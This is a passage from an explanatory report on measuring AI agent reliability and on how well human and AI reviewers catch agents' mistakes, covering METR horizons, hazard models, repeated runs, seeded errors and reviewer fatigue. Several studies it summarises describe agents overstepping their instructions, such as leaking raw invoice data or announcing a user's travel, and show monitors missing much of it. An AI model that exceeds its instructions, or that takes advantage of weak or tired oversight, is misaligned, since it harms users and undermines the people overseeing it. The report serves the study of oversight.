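Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of the argument rests on differences between the benchmark tasks and real work that METR itself lists. A program has to be able to score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes or require the agent to use a limited resource carefully. The claim is too strong for software tasks with clear answers, but the objection is a serious one for hybrid teams, whose work involves other people and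 agents and can include irreversible mistakes.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

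Evidence from inside companies supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, and neither OpenAI's internal tasks nor METR's are a general sample. Still, a hospital would be unwise to assume that a model with an 80% horizon of an hour on METR's tasks would have the same horizon on the hospital's tasks.

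### The half-life model and declining hazards

The 99% column of the table depended on the choice of curve, and each curve implies something about how agents fail. In Ord's proposal of 2025, an agent has a constant hazard for every minute that the task would take a person. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model has one free parameter, so the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

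Ord tested this on METR's first results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. These are also the assumptions behind p^n, except that here task length is measured in minutes instead of decisions.

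Ord's constant-hazard model fits the newer AI models less well. In the table, their 80% horizons are between 10% and 20% of their 50% horizons. Their success rates start to fall earlier than they would under a constant hazard, and then fall more slowly. For Claude Opus 4.6, Ord's model would give an 80% horizon of three and a half hours instead of 68 minutes, and a 99% horizon of ten minutes instead of 20 seconds.

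An obvious explanation is that the hazard declines, so an agent is most likely to fail early in a task. Zhao cites two analyses that reached this conclusion, one by Fergus Hamilton in January 2026 and one by Ord the next month. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a number called the shape to the half-life model. The hazard is constant if the shape is 1, falls if it is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. He reported shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazards "systematically decline as the task goes on".

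This would be very good for a long project, because an agent that had completed 79 decisions would be less likely to go wrong at the 80th than it was at the first. It would also be surprising, given the evidence that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

However, a success curve can have this shape even if no task has a falling hazard. Suppose that an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks and has a constant hazard on each kind, with a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 31% on seven-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. This means that 28% of runs fail in the first hour, but only 7% of the runs that survive seven hours fail in the eighth. The hazard appears to have dropped to a quarter of its starting value because nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed by then, and the remaining successes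 come from easy ones.

Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. He also suggested it as one explanation for the human results in METR's data. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict 6%. Perhaps people recover better from their mistakes, but mixing people of different ability would give a similar curve.

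Zhao shows that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can exactly produce any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less and any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, including every Weibull curve of that kind that Hamilton reported. Zhao also simulated an agent whose hazard was constant within each task but whose tasks varied in difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape of 0.53, which implies a steeper apparent decline in hazard than Hamilton found in the best models. More data of the same kind would let METR measure the curve more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the hazard falls within tasks or only varies between them, because both can produce the same curve.

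### What a second run of the same task adds

Running the same task more than once provides information that the curve lacks. Suppose that two agents each succeed in half of their runs. They can still differ in pass^2, the probability that two independent runs of a randomly chosen task both succeed. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^2 is 50%. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding on every task, its pass^2 is only 25%.

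Researchers estimate pass^2 for a task as the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. With y successes in n runs, this share is y(y − 1)/(n(n − 1)), so three successes in five runs give 0.30. Squaring the success rate of 0.6 would give 0.36, which is too high because it also pairs each run with itself. Averaging these estimates over tasks gives pass^2 for the whole set.

METR's tasks are closer to the always-or-never case. If the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes a human, and all runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be unanimous, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The actual share is 83%. An agent that has succeeded at one of these tasks will therefore probably succeed at it again. On the puzzles with a missing sentence, the model's three-run results were close to what independent chance would produce, so consistency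 evidently depends on both the agent and the tasks.

A high pass^k is useful to anyone who gives an agent the same job every week, but less useful for a project of 100 different decisions. Either agent in the example above has a 25% chance of succeeding at both of two different tasks chosen at random. But someone can find out which tasks the consistent agent always fails and give them to a person, which is impossible if an agent has a 50% chance of failing every task.

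Zhao uses the agreement between runs to study the hazard. In the model, each task has a difficulty Z, and the hazard within a task has a shape k. (This k is not the number of runs in pass^k.) A run of a task with human time t succeeds with probability

exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

where s only sets the scale of time. As before, the hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. Averaging over all the difficulties gives the single-run curve S(t).

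Now let the agent attempt the same task twice, and assume that the runs are independent once the task is fixed. The chance that both succeed is the square of the expression above, exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). Because 2t^k equals (2^(1/k) t)^k, this is also the chance that a single run succeeds at a task of the same difficulty Z that is 2^(1/k) times as long. That holds for every Z, so it holds for the average as well:

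chance that both runs succeed = S(2^(1/k) t)

If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of a two-hour task, since both expose the agent to two hours of the same hazard. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so a single task as risky as two one-hour runs is shorter than two hours. It is longer than two hours if the hazard falls.

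If an agent's success rate follows a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, a single run at the 50% horizon succeeds half the time whatever k is. The probability that two runs of the same task both succeed is 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)), which is 33% if k is 0.8 (a falling hazard), 36% if k is 1 (a constant hazard) and 43% if k is 2 (a rising hazard). All three hazards produce the same horizon curve. The curve alone shows only that k is at least as large as the slope, because differences between tasks can make a hazard appear to fall but not to rise.

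### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data. One has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the other, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent replications. For each model, Zhao fitted the single-run curve and then measured how far it had to shift to match the rate of double success. This shift, measured in doublings of human time, is an estimate of 1/k.

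None of the 95% intervals in the main analyses was entirely above 1, which would indicate a falling hazard. Zhao rightly calls this a failure to detect a decline, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. The estimates for the strongest models suggested a rising hazard. In the older release, GPT-5 had a shift of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Succeeding in two runs of a one-hour task was therefore as hard for it as succeeding in one run of a task of about 74 minutes, whereas a constant hazard would predict 120 minutes. All five leading models in that release had intervals below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches.

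The newer release gives weaker support. Nine of its ten leading models had intervals below 1 when Zhao used all pairs of runs. Only five had enough runs from different batches for the stricter comparison, and three of those five had intervals below 1. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were expert estimates rather than measured, no leading model had an interval below 1. The result for the newer models therefore depends on how METR obtained its human times, and Zhao could not determine why.

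The reanalysis also depends on several assumptions that the data can't verify: the single-run curve is log-logistic, the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and METR's choice of tasks to rerun didn't depend on the results in a way that distorts the comparison.

The assumption most likely to cause problems is that runs are independent. If a server problem ruins a whole batch, its runs agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and this agreement can't be distinguished from a rising hazard by the method. Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but in simulations the test detected a true excess correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time. Random errors in the human times would bias the estimates in the opposite direction and hide a rising hazard.

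This new preprint has a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text. The shift formula takes a few lines to check, and the conclusion that horizon curves cannot prove a declining hazard is sound. The evidence for a rising hazard is much less secure, and someone else needs to reproduce it.

Estimating an agent's reliability from repeated runs doesn't require taking a position on hazards. Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint in which Alfredo Merlet Echavarría fitted pass^4 curves to the same METR data. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was, on average, the ordinary 50% horizon divided by about 2.3 to 2.4. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon falls to about five hours when all four runs must succeed.

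### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Horizons and pass^k reduce each run to success or failure under fixed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's behaviour more broadly, covering its consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 verified τ-bench airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times.

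Consistency includes whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time, but the most important part concerns outcomes. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task that succeeds in all five runs or in none scores 1. A task that succeeds in four runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The models scored low overall, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

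An agent that fails every task gets a perfect result on this consistency score, whereas one with a 90% chance of success on every task would score about 0.71 over five runs. An agent that improves from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time gets a lower score, although most users would prefer the improved version. The formula also inflates scores when there are few runs. With five runs per task, coin tossing scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

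For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues changed the conditions and compared accuracy:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1

They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of data, or reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled failing tools and new formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where reading a question slightly differently can lead an agent to run a different search. The ratio can understate the damage, because an agent still scores 1 if, after a rewording, it fails five tasks it used to solve and solves five it used to fail.

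Predictability is about whether an agent knows when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked it for its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose two agents both succeed 70% of the time. The first always reports 70% confidence and scores 0.79. The second reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, and scores 0.97. The first agent is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its success rate, but that confidence doesn't help a supervisor choose which results to check. For someone supervising twenty agents, an agent's ability to tell its own successes from its failures matters more than its calibration. Recent models have become better calibrated. Their ability to tell successes from failures has generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some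 of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. The newest models committed far fewer violations on τ-bench, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind. GPT-4o rated severity from 0 to 10, and Rabanser and colleagues converted the ratings to weights. GPT-4o's instructions placed the exposure of personal data between 6 and 8, which converts to a weight of only 0.5, so a hospital would presumably want to set its own weights.

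The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Across 24 months of model releases it rose only slightly, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not automatically bring reliability. The results support this for robustness to rewording and for how well agents recognise their own failures. The evidence is less clear for consistency, because an agent's consistency score can fall when it starts to solve tasks it used to fail. Both benchmarks are also narrow, and the researchers tested only one agent design on each.

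They don't claim to have measured reliability in the engineering sense, the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For agents in general, nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or what conditions it will work in. A hospital planning one migration can decide all three for itself. It could run its agents several times on copies of old records, with reworded instructions and broken connections, and learn more about its own project than it could from any general benchmark.

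### The same task at several lengths

Even with repeated runs of whole tasks, Zhao's k describes the hazard within a task only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a complete one-hour task. This can't be tested with METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths. A k above 1 could mean that runs get worse as they go on, for example because mistakes accumulate. It could also mean that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents from the first minute, and by more than the extra time suggests.

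If the agent becomes less reliable as a run goes on, the hospital could hand the work to a fresh agent every 20 decisions, with a checked summary of what has been settled. If long tasks are harder throughout, fresh agents would help little, and the hospital would do better to give the hard decisions to people. To tell which explanation is true, researchers would have to cut the same task to several lengths and run each version repeatedly.

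## Measuring how often people and checking agents catch mistakes

If the hospital gives the hard decisions to people, or has people approve what its agents propose, the outcome depends on how often somebody notices a mistake. In the repair model, the invented team fixes 30% of its outstanding mistakes at each decision, but that figure is an assumption. To replace it with a measurement, the hospital can test how often each checker, whether a person or another agent, misses a mistake and how often it flags a correct decision as wrong.

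### Two error rates for every check

Let c be a check's catch rate and f its false alarm rate. Suppose the checker corrects every mistake it finds and spoils every correct decision it wrongly flags. If a share e of the decisions was wrong before the check, the share wrong afterwards is

e′ = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

A reviewer who finds 40% of mistakes (c) and spoils 1% of correct decisions (f) would make the invented team less accurate. The team gets 1% of its decisions wrong (e), so in 10,000 decisions she would correct 40 of the 100 mistakes and introduce 99 new ones, raising the mistake rate from 1% to 1.6%. A check like this does more harm than good whenever e is below f/(c + f), which is 2.4% in her case. As agents make fewer mistakes, checkers must spoil fewer correct decisions to remain useful.

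If the reviewer only flags decisions and someone else makes the final call, a false alarm wastes time instead of causing a mistake. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the reviewer would raise about five false flags and 0.4 correct ones per 100 of the team's decisions. About one flag in 13 would point to a real mistake, so the person checking the flags might soon stop looking carefully.

### Planting mistakes to test a check

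The easiest way to measure a catch rate is to plant mistakes in known places. The tester alters some decisions in a batch that experts have verified, then gives the whole batch to the reviewer as ordinary work. The share of altered decisions that she flags estimates the catch rate, c, and the share of unaltered ones that she flags estimates the false alarm rate, f. If nobody has verified the unaltered decisions, any real mistake she flags among them will be counted as a false alarm. Someone outside the review also has to keep a list of the planted mistakes and remove any that she misses, which is a good reason to run the test on a copy of the hospital's records.

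Suppose the reviewer finds 20 of 50 seeded mistakes. Her estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. If she also finds 12 natural mistakes in the same batch, it probably contained about 30 (12/0.4), so about 18 remain. That estimate holds only if the seeds are as hard to find as the natural mistakes.

The method also works for checking agents. They have a poor record of locating first mistakes, which is a reason to test them before relying on them. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes several studies that feed agents false tool results. One of them, Tao and Yin's ToxicBench, counts how often an agent accepts an altered value, flags a problem, runs a check, or runs a check and then adopts the wrong value. Because of that last possibility, a tester should count the planted mistakes an agent corrects rather than the checks it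 runs.

Seeding misleads if the planted mistakes are too easy. Someone asked to invent an error in a patient's record might enter a birth date in the future, whereas a natural error might be a plausible allergy that belongs to another patient. The choice of seeds can change the result completely. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people to allow or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. The participants refused 79% of the time when the assistant wanted to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of the time when it wanted to phone the airport to confirm a flight. A tester who had planted only public posts would have concluded that people catch four in five unauthorised actions, and one who had planted only phone calls would have concluded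 that they catch one in eight. (Some participants may have thought the call was a good idea, in which case they disagreed with Yan's standard and didn't miss anything.)

The team's own past mistakes make better seeds than invented ones, but a record of them includes only the mistakes that somebody found. Those found months later, through a complaint or an audit, are especially valuable because the ordinary checks missed them.

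Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual. Seeding too many errors can reveal the test, since someone who finds an error in every second record will expect more. In real work, where perhaps one record in 100 is wrong, the same person may skim. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting occasional errors, which they call canaries, during normal work and using a missed one as the signal for a break, a rotation or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. Such use could also distort the measurement, because a reviewer who is penalized for missed seeds but not for false alarms is safest flagging everything.

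### Experiments on people checking AI

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better information helps people refuse bad requests from agents. It uses cases like this one: a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks for permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the tool is allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

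Each of the 80 volunteers decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The first group saw only a short description of the requested action, and the second also saw its exact details. The third saw all of this plus the user's instructions and a full log in time order. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but rearranged so that a single statement linked the earlier steps to their consequence.

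The volunteers caught 45% of violations with the short description, 68% with the full log, and 76% when the log's steps were linked. Linking the steps may not have caused the last increase, because after adjustment the 95% credible interval for its effect ran from a decrease of 4 percentage points to an increase of 20. The median time per decision was 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the full log, and 33 with the linked version.

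False alarms rose along with the catch rate, from 8% to 14%, although these figures rest on only 10 and 17 refusals. If 1% of requests were violations instead of half, only about one refusal in 20 would stop a real violation with either the plainest or the fullest display. The fuller display would stop more violations in total, but it would also lead to more refusals of acceptable requests. That trade-off is probably worthwhile if a leak of patient data does far more harm than a delayed email.

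In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action separately blocked 60% of the unauthorised actions and allowed 94% of the required ones. They spent about eight seconds on each action. Another 35 people first set standing rules for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things and read private data. For each rule, they chose "always", "never" or "ask". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of unauthorised actions. Yan recruited some of its members after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between the groups is less reliable than each group's low catch rate.

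Even when people can question an AI at length, instead of quickly approving its actions, they can end up less accurate than the AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants made a guess, discussed the question with a GPT-3.5 model and then gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. Its answer to a direct question was right for exactly three of each person's four questions, so participants would have scored 75% by accepting that answer every time. Their final answers were right 71% of the time.

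In the published figures, participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a catch rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they abandoned about 18% of the model's correct answers. By the formula above, a check with these rates helps only if the model is wrong more than about 32% of the time. The 38% overstates how often participants caught mistakes on their own, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation.

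Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no clear overall benefit.

The second experiment allowed much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of the freelancers also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. That half answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Such a check can do harm even if it changes nothing, because whoever relies on it will believe that someone has verified the work.

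| Check | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action (Hossain and colleagues) | 45% | 8% |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% |
| Details, instructions and full log | 68% | 13% |
| The same facts, linked to their consequence | 76% | 14% |
| Separate approval of every action (Yan) | 60% | 6% |
| Conversation with the model about its answer (Recchia and colleagues) | about 38% | about 18% |

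None of these rates would carry over directly to a hospital. The participants were volunteers or hired for the study, most had no expertise in the subject, and they saw far more mistakes than a reviewer normally would. But the table is a reason to distrust any plan that assumes, without measuring, that human reviewers will catch at least 90% of mistakes.

### Successive checks

Most projects have more than one check. Suppose the invented project has ten checkpoints, one after every ten decisions, and that each catches 40% of the mistakes present. The team then fixes the mistakes caught. For simplicity, suppose also that false alarms do no damage.

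If each check catches mistakes independently of the others, a mistake in the first ten decisions survives all ten checks with probability 0.6^10, or 0.6%. A mistake in the last ten decisions goes through only one check and survives 60% of the time. Over all 100 decisions, an average of 0.15 mistakes survive per project, and a project has a 14% chance of ending with at least one.

Now suppose that a mistake missed once is always missed, perhaps because it looks normal to anyone who reads it. The first check after a mistake still catches it 40% of the time, but later checks catch none of the mistakes that the first one missed. Each decision then has a 0.6% chance of leaving a permanent mistake, so the probability that the project ends with at least one is 1 − 0.994^100, or 45%. To bring that down to 14% without making the checks more independent, the team would have to raise the catch rate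 from 40% to 85%.

Real checks probably fall in between. If half of the mistakes were easy, with a 70% chance of being caught at each check, and half were hard, with a 10% chance, the first check would still catch 40% of mistakes on average. The project would end with an uncaught mistake 27% of the time.

The hospital can measure how often two of its checks miss the same mistakes by sending the same seeded mistakes through both, without telling the second reviewer what the first one found. If each reviewer catches 40% and they are independent, both will miss 36 of every 100 seeded mistakes. If the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, both will miss 60. With the mixture of easy and hard mistakes, both would miss 45, because the second reviewer would catch only 25% of what the first had missed. The catch rate on mistakes the first check missed, 25% in this case, is the one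 to use in planning a second check.

Two agents built on the same model may miss the same mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Adding a second AI reviewer therefore brought in fewer new criticisms than adding a person would have. Agreement on correct criticisms is a reason to test whether the AI reviewers also overlooked the same flaws, but it doesn't prove that they did.

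Even a person and a program can fail together if one depends on the other for information. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file, and it detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test without people. The linked display in their experiment is meant to get its statements from this monitor. If the monitor misses a violation, the display won't show it, and a reviewer who relies on the display will probably miss it too.

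### Estimating the mistakes that nobody found

Seeding takes preparation, but a hospital that has only two reviewers' lists of mistakes can estimate how many both reviewers missed by using a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 mistakes and another, working separately, finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 30, or two thirds. If she found two thirds of all the other mistakes as well, her 40 are two thirds of the total, so the total is 60. In general, if the lists contain n₁ and n₂ mistakes and share m,

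estimated total = n₁n₂ / m

Together the reviewers found 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 different mistakes, so about ten remain. This estimate is rough because the overlap depends partly on chance. With an overlap of 18, the formula would give about 15 missed mistakes, and with an overlap of 22 it would give about seven.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes the reviewers are independent. If both tend to find the easy mistakes, their lists overlap more than they should, so m is too large and the estimated total is too low. In an extreme case, there might be 60 mistakes that either reviewer could notice and another 40 that neither ever would. The lists would look the same, with 30 mistakes on one, 40 on the other and 20 on both. The formula would still give 60, but the true total would be 100, and the reviewers would have missed 50 mistakes instead of 10.

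Estimates from two human reviewers are therefore best read as a minimum, and estimates from two copies of one model are even less reliable. But if one reviewer concentrates on medication and the other on addresses, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

False alarms need to be removed from the lists before the mistakes are counted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct, so nearly one in five was not. If five of the 40 mistakes reported by the second reviewer were false alarms that the first reviewer didn't share, removing them would lower the estimate from 60 to about 53.

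### Who should check last

If reviewers can change the work as well as comment on it, the last one can undo what the others got right. Zhong's 2025 paper, *Optimal Integration*, derives a rule for choosing who goes last. Each reviewer's score is the rate at which they correct mistakes divided by the rate at which they introduce new ones, and the reviewer with the highest score goes last.

Suppose 20% of a set of decisions are wrong. An AI corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and spoils 5% of the correct ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 12. A person corrects 40% and spoils 1%, a ratio of 40. If the AI checks first, the mistake rate falls from 20% to 12%, and the person then reduces it to 8.1%. If the person checks first, it falls to 12.8%, and the AI then reduces it to 9.5%.

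The formula from the start of this section explains why. Applying it twice in each order and subtracting one result from the other gives

(error with 1 before 2) − (error with 2 before 1) = c₁f₂ − c₂f₁

Which order is better doesn't depend on the starting error rate, e. The first order is better if c₁f₂ < c₂f₁, or equivalently if c₁/f₁ < c₂/f₂. The second member can correct new mistakes made by the first, but nobody corrects the second member's. In the example, the AI removes 8 percentage points of error and the person only 3.9, but the person should still go last because she introduces so few new mistakes.

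The rule still holds if the person and the AI tend to miss some of the same mistakes. If the person could correct only 25% of the original mistakes that the AI missed, instead of 40%, the final error rates would be 9.3% with the person last and 10.7% with the AI last. Both are worse than before, but the difference between them is the same. The rule also assumes that missing a mistake and spoiling a correct decision are equally harmful, which is rarely true in a hospital. In the model in *Optimal Integration*, which also accounts for effort, people at an early stage put in less effort and concentrate on correcting errors, while people at a late stage work harder and concentrate on not adding any.

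In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model first examined each of the 18 actions and either allowed it or referred it to the participant, who made the final decision. The model referred all seven unauthorised actions and three of the 11 required ones. The participants then approved 46% of the unauthorised actions. If the model had made the final decision and blocked whatever it referred, no unauthorised action would have gone through, but neither would the three required ones. The experiment used only 18 actions, with one fixed decision by the model on each, so it is weak evidence of how good such models are in general. But it does mean that a hospital can't take a checking agent's catch rate as the team's catch rate if a person may overrule the agent.

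### Review load and tired overseers

The experiments so far gave people a manageable number of decisions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to review when the amount of work grew. In June 2025, a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

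The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. The share of pull requests with automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

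Reviewers can't catch mistakes in work they don't review, so the share of all mistakes they catch is their catch rate on reviewed work multiplied by the share of work they review. If commented reviews caught 40% of mistakes and silent approvals caught none, the share of all mistakes caught by human review at this company would have fallen from 16% to 8%. Assuming that silent approvals catch nothing is harsh, since people can read carefully and have no comments.

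The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that the measure misses defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may have made up for the missing human ones, or more mistakes may have got through and not yet surfaced. Planting known mistakes in changes sent through both kinds of review could have shown which explanation was right. The study also covers only one company, which has generous AI budgets, and it can't separate the effect of the heavier load from that of the new automated reviews.

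Other sources describe people who have stopped checking altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software workers grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

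Mitchell and colleagues build a general argument on observations like these. An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, understand its tools and judge each step as an expert would, while the agent produces more material than anyone can read. Constant requests for approval wear people down until they stop paying attention. A better agent needs correcting less often, so its overseer knows less about what it is doing when it makes a rare serious mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they also expect people to lose their skills over time.

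Developers often train agents on human feedback. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count approval as success, training will favour easily skimmed plans over correct ones. The next generation of agents would then be harder to oversee.

This position paper has no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. But they reply that no display fully eliminates the fatigue of long sessions or the gap between what an overseer can do and what the system requires, and that explanations can make people trust an agent too much.

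The experimental evidence is mixed. People caught far more violations when Hossain and colleagues showed them the instructions and the history of a file, so at least part of the low catch rate comes from withholding this information, not from any decline in the reviewers. However, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed errors in long records of agents' actions, and that a redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the oversight strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

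Whether review works may depend on good feedback. Software agents recovered from most of their first mistakes because failing tests exposed them, and a human reviewer with the same tests would have an easier job than one with only the agent's account of its work. But none of these experiments tested whether reviewers improve, or at least stay alert, when they learn which mistakes they missed. Seeding mistakes would make such a test possible, because the tester knows which records are wrong and can tell a reviewer the same day that she approved one.

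They would also help show whether a team's overseers are tiring. If the hospital's reviewer rejects fewer and fewer of the agents' proposals, the agents may be making fewer mistakes or she may be catching fewer, because the share she rejects is ec + (1 − e)f. If she still finds the same share of equally hard seeds at the end of a shift, or with twice the usual number of proposals to review, the agents have probably improved. If she finds a smaller share, she needs a smaller load or a rest, however good the agents appear to be.

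## Comparing the team with its members working alone

A reviewer who stays alert all day may still leave the hospital worse off than if its AI agents had worked alone, because she also overturns some of their correct decisions. To find out whether she does, the hospital has to give the same work to three groups, or arms: its people alone, its AI agents alone, and the team.

Suppose in such a test the people alone get 80% of decisions right, the AI alone gets 92% and the team gets 88%. The team does eight percentage points better than the people, which is augmentation, but four points worse than the AI, so there is no synergy. A hospital that didn't test the AI alone would see only the eight-point gain and might take it as proof that people and AI work better together than either does alone.

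Some researchers think the AI-only arm is unnecessary. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), a study of people who annotated videos with AI help, argues that the stakes were too high to let the AI work alone, so only the comparison with people really mattered. The study measured the AI's performance anyway, and teams with either the zealous or the restrained AI did better than people or AI alone. The argument is reasonable where law or safety rules out full automation, but the arm is still worth running. If it shows that reviewers make the agents' work less accurate, the hospital can keep the reviewers in charge and change what they review.

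Chance can also make the team look worse than its better member. Suppose the people, the AI and the team are all right 80% of the time, and each is tested on its own random set of 100 decisions. The higher of the two solo scores will average about 82%, because choosing the higher score favors whichever member was luckier. On average, the team will then seem to lose about two points by working together. To avoid this, the hospital can use one batch of decisions to find out which member is better and a fresh batch to compare that member with the team.

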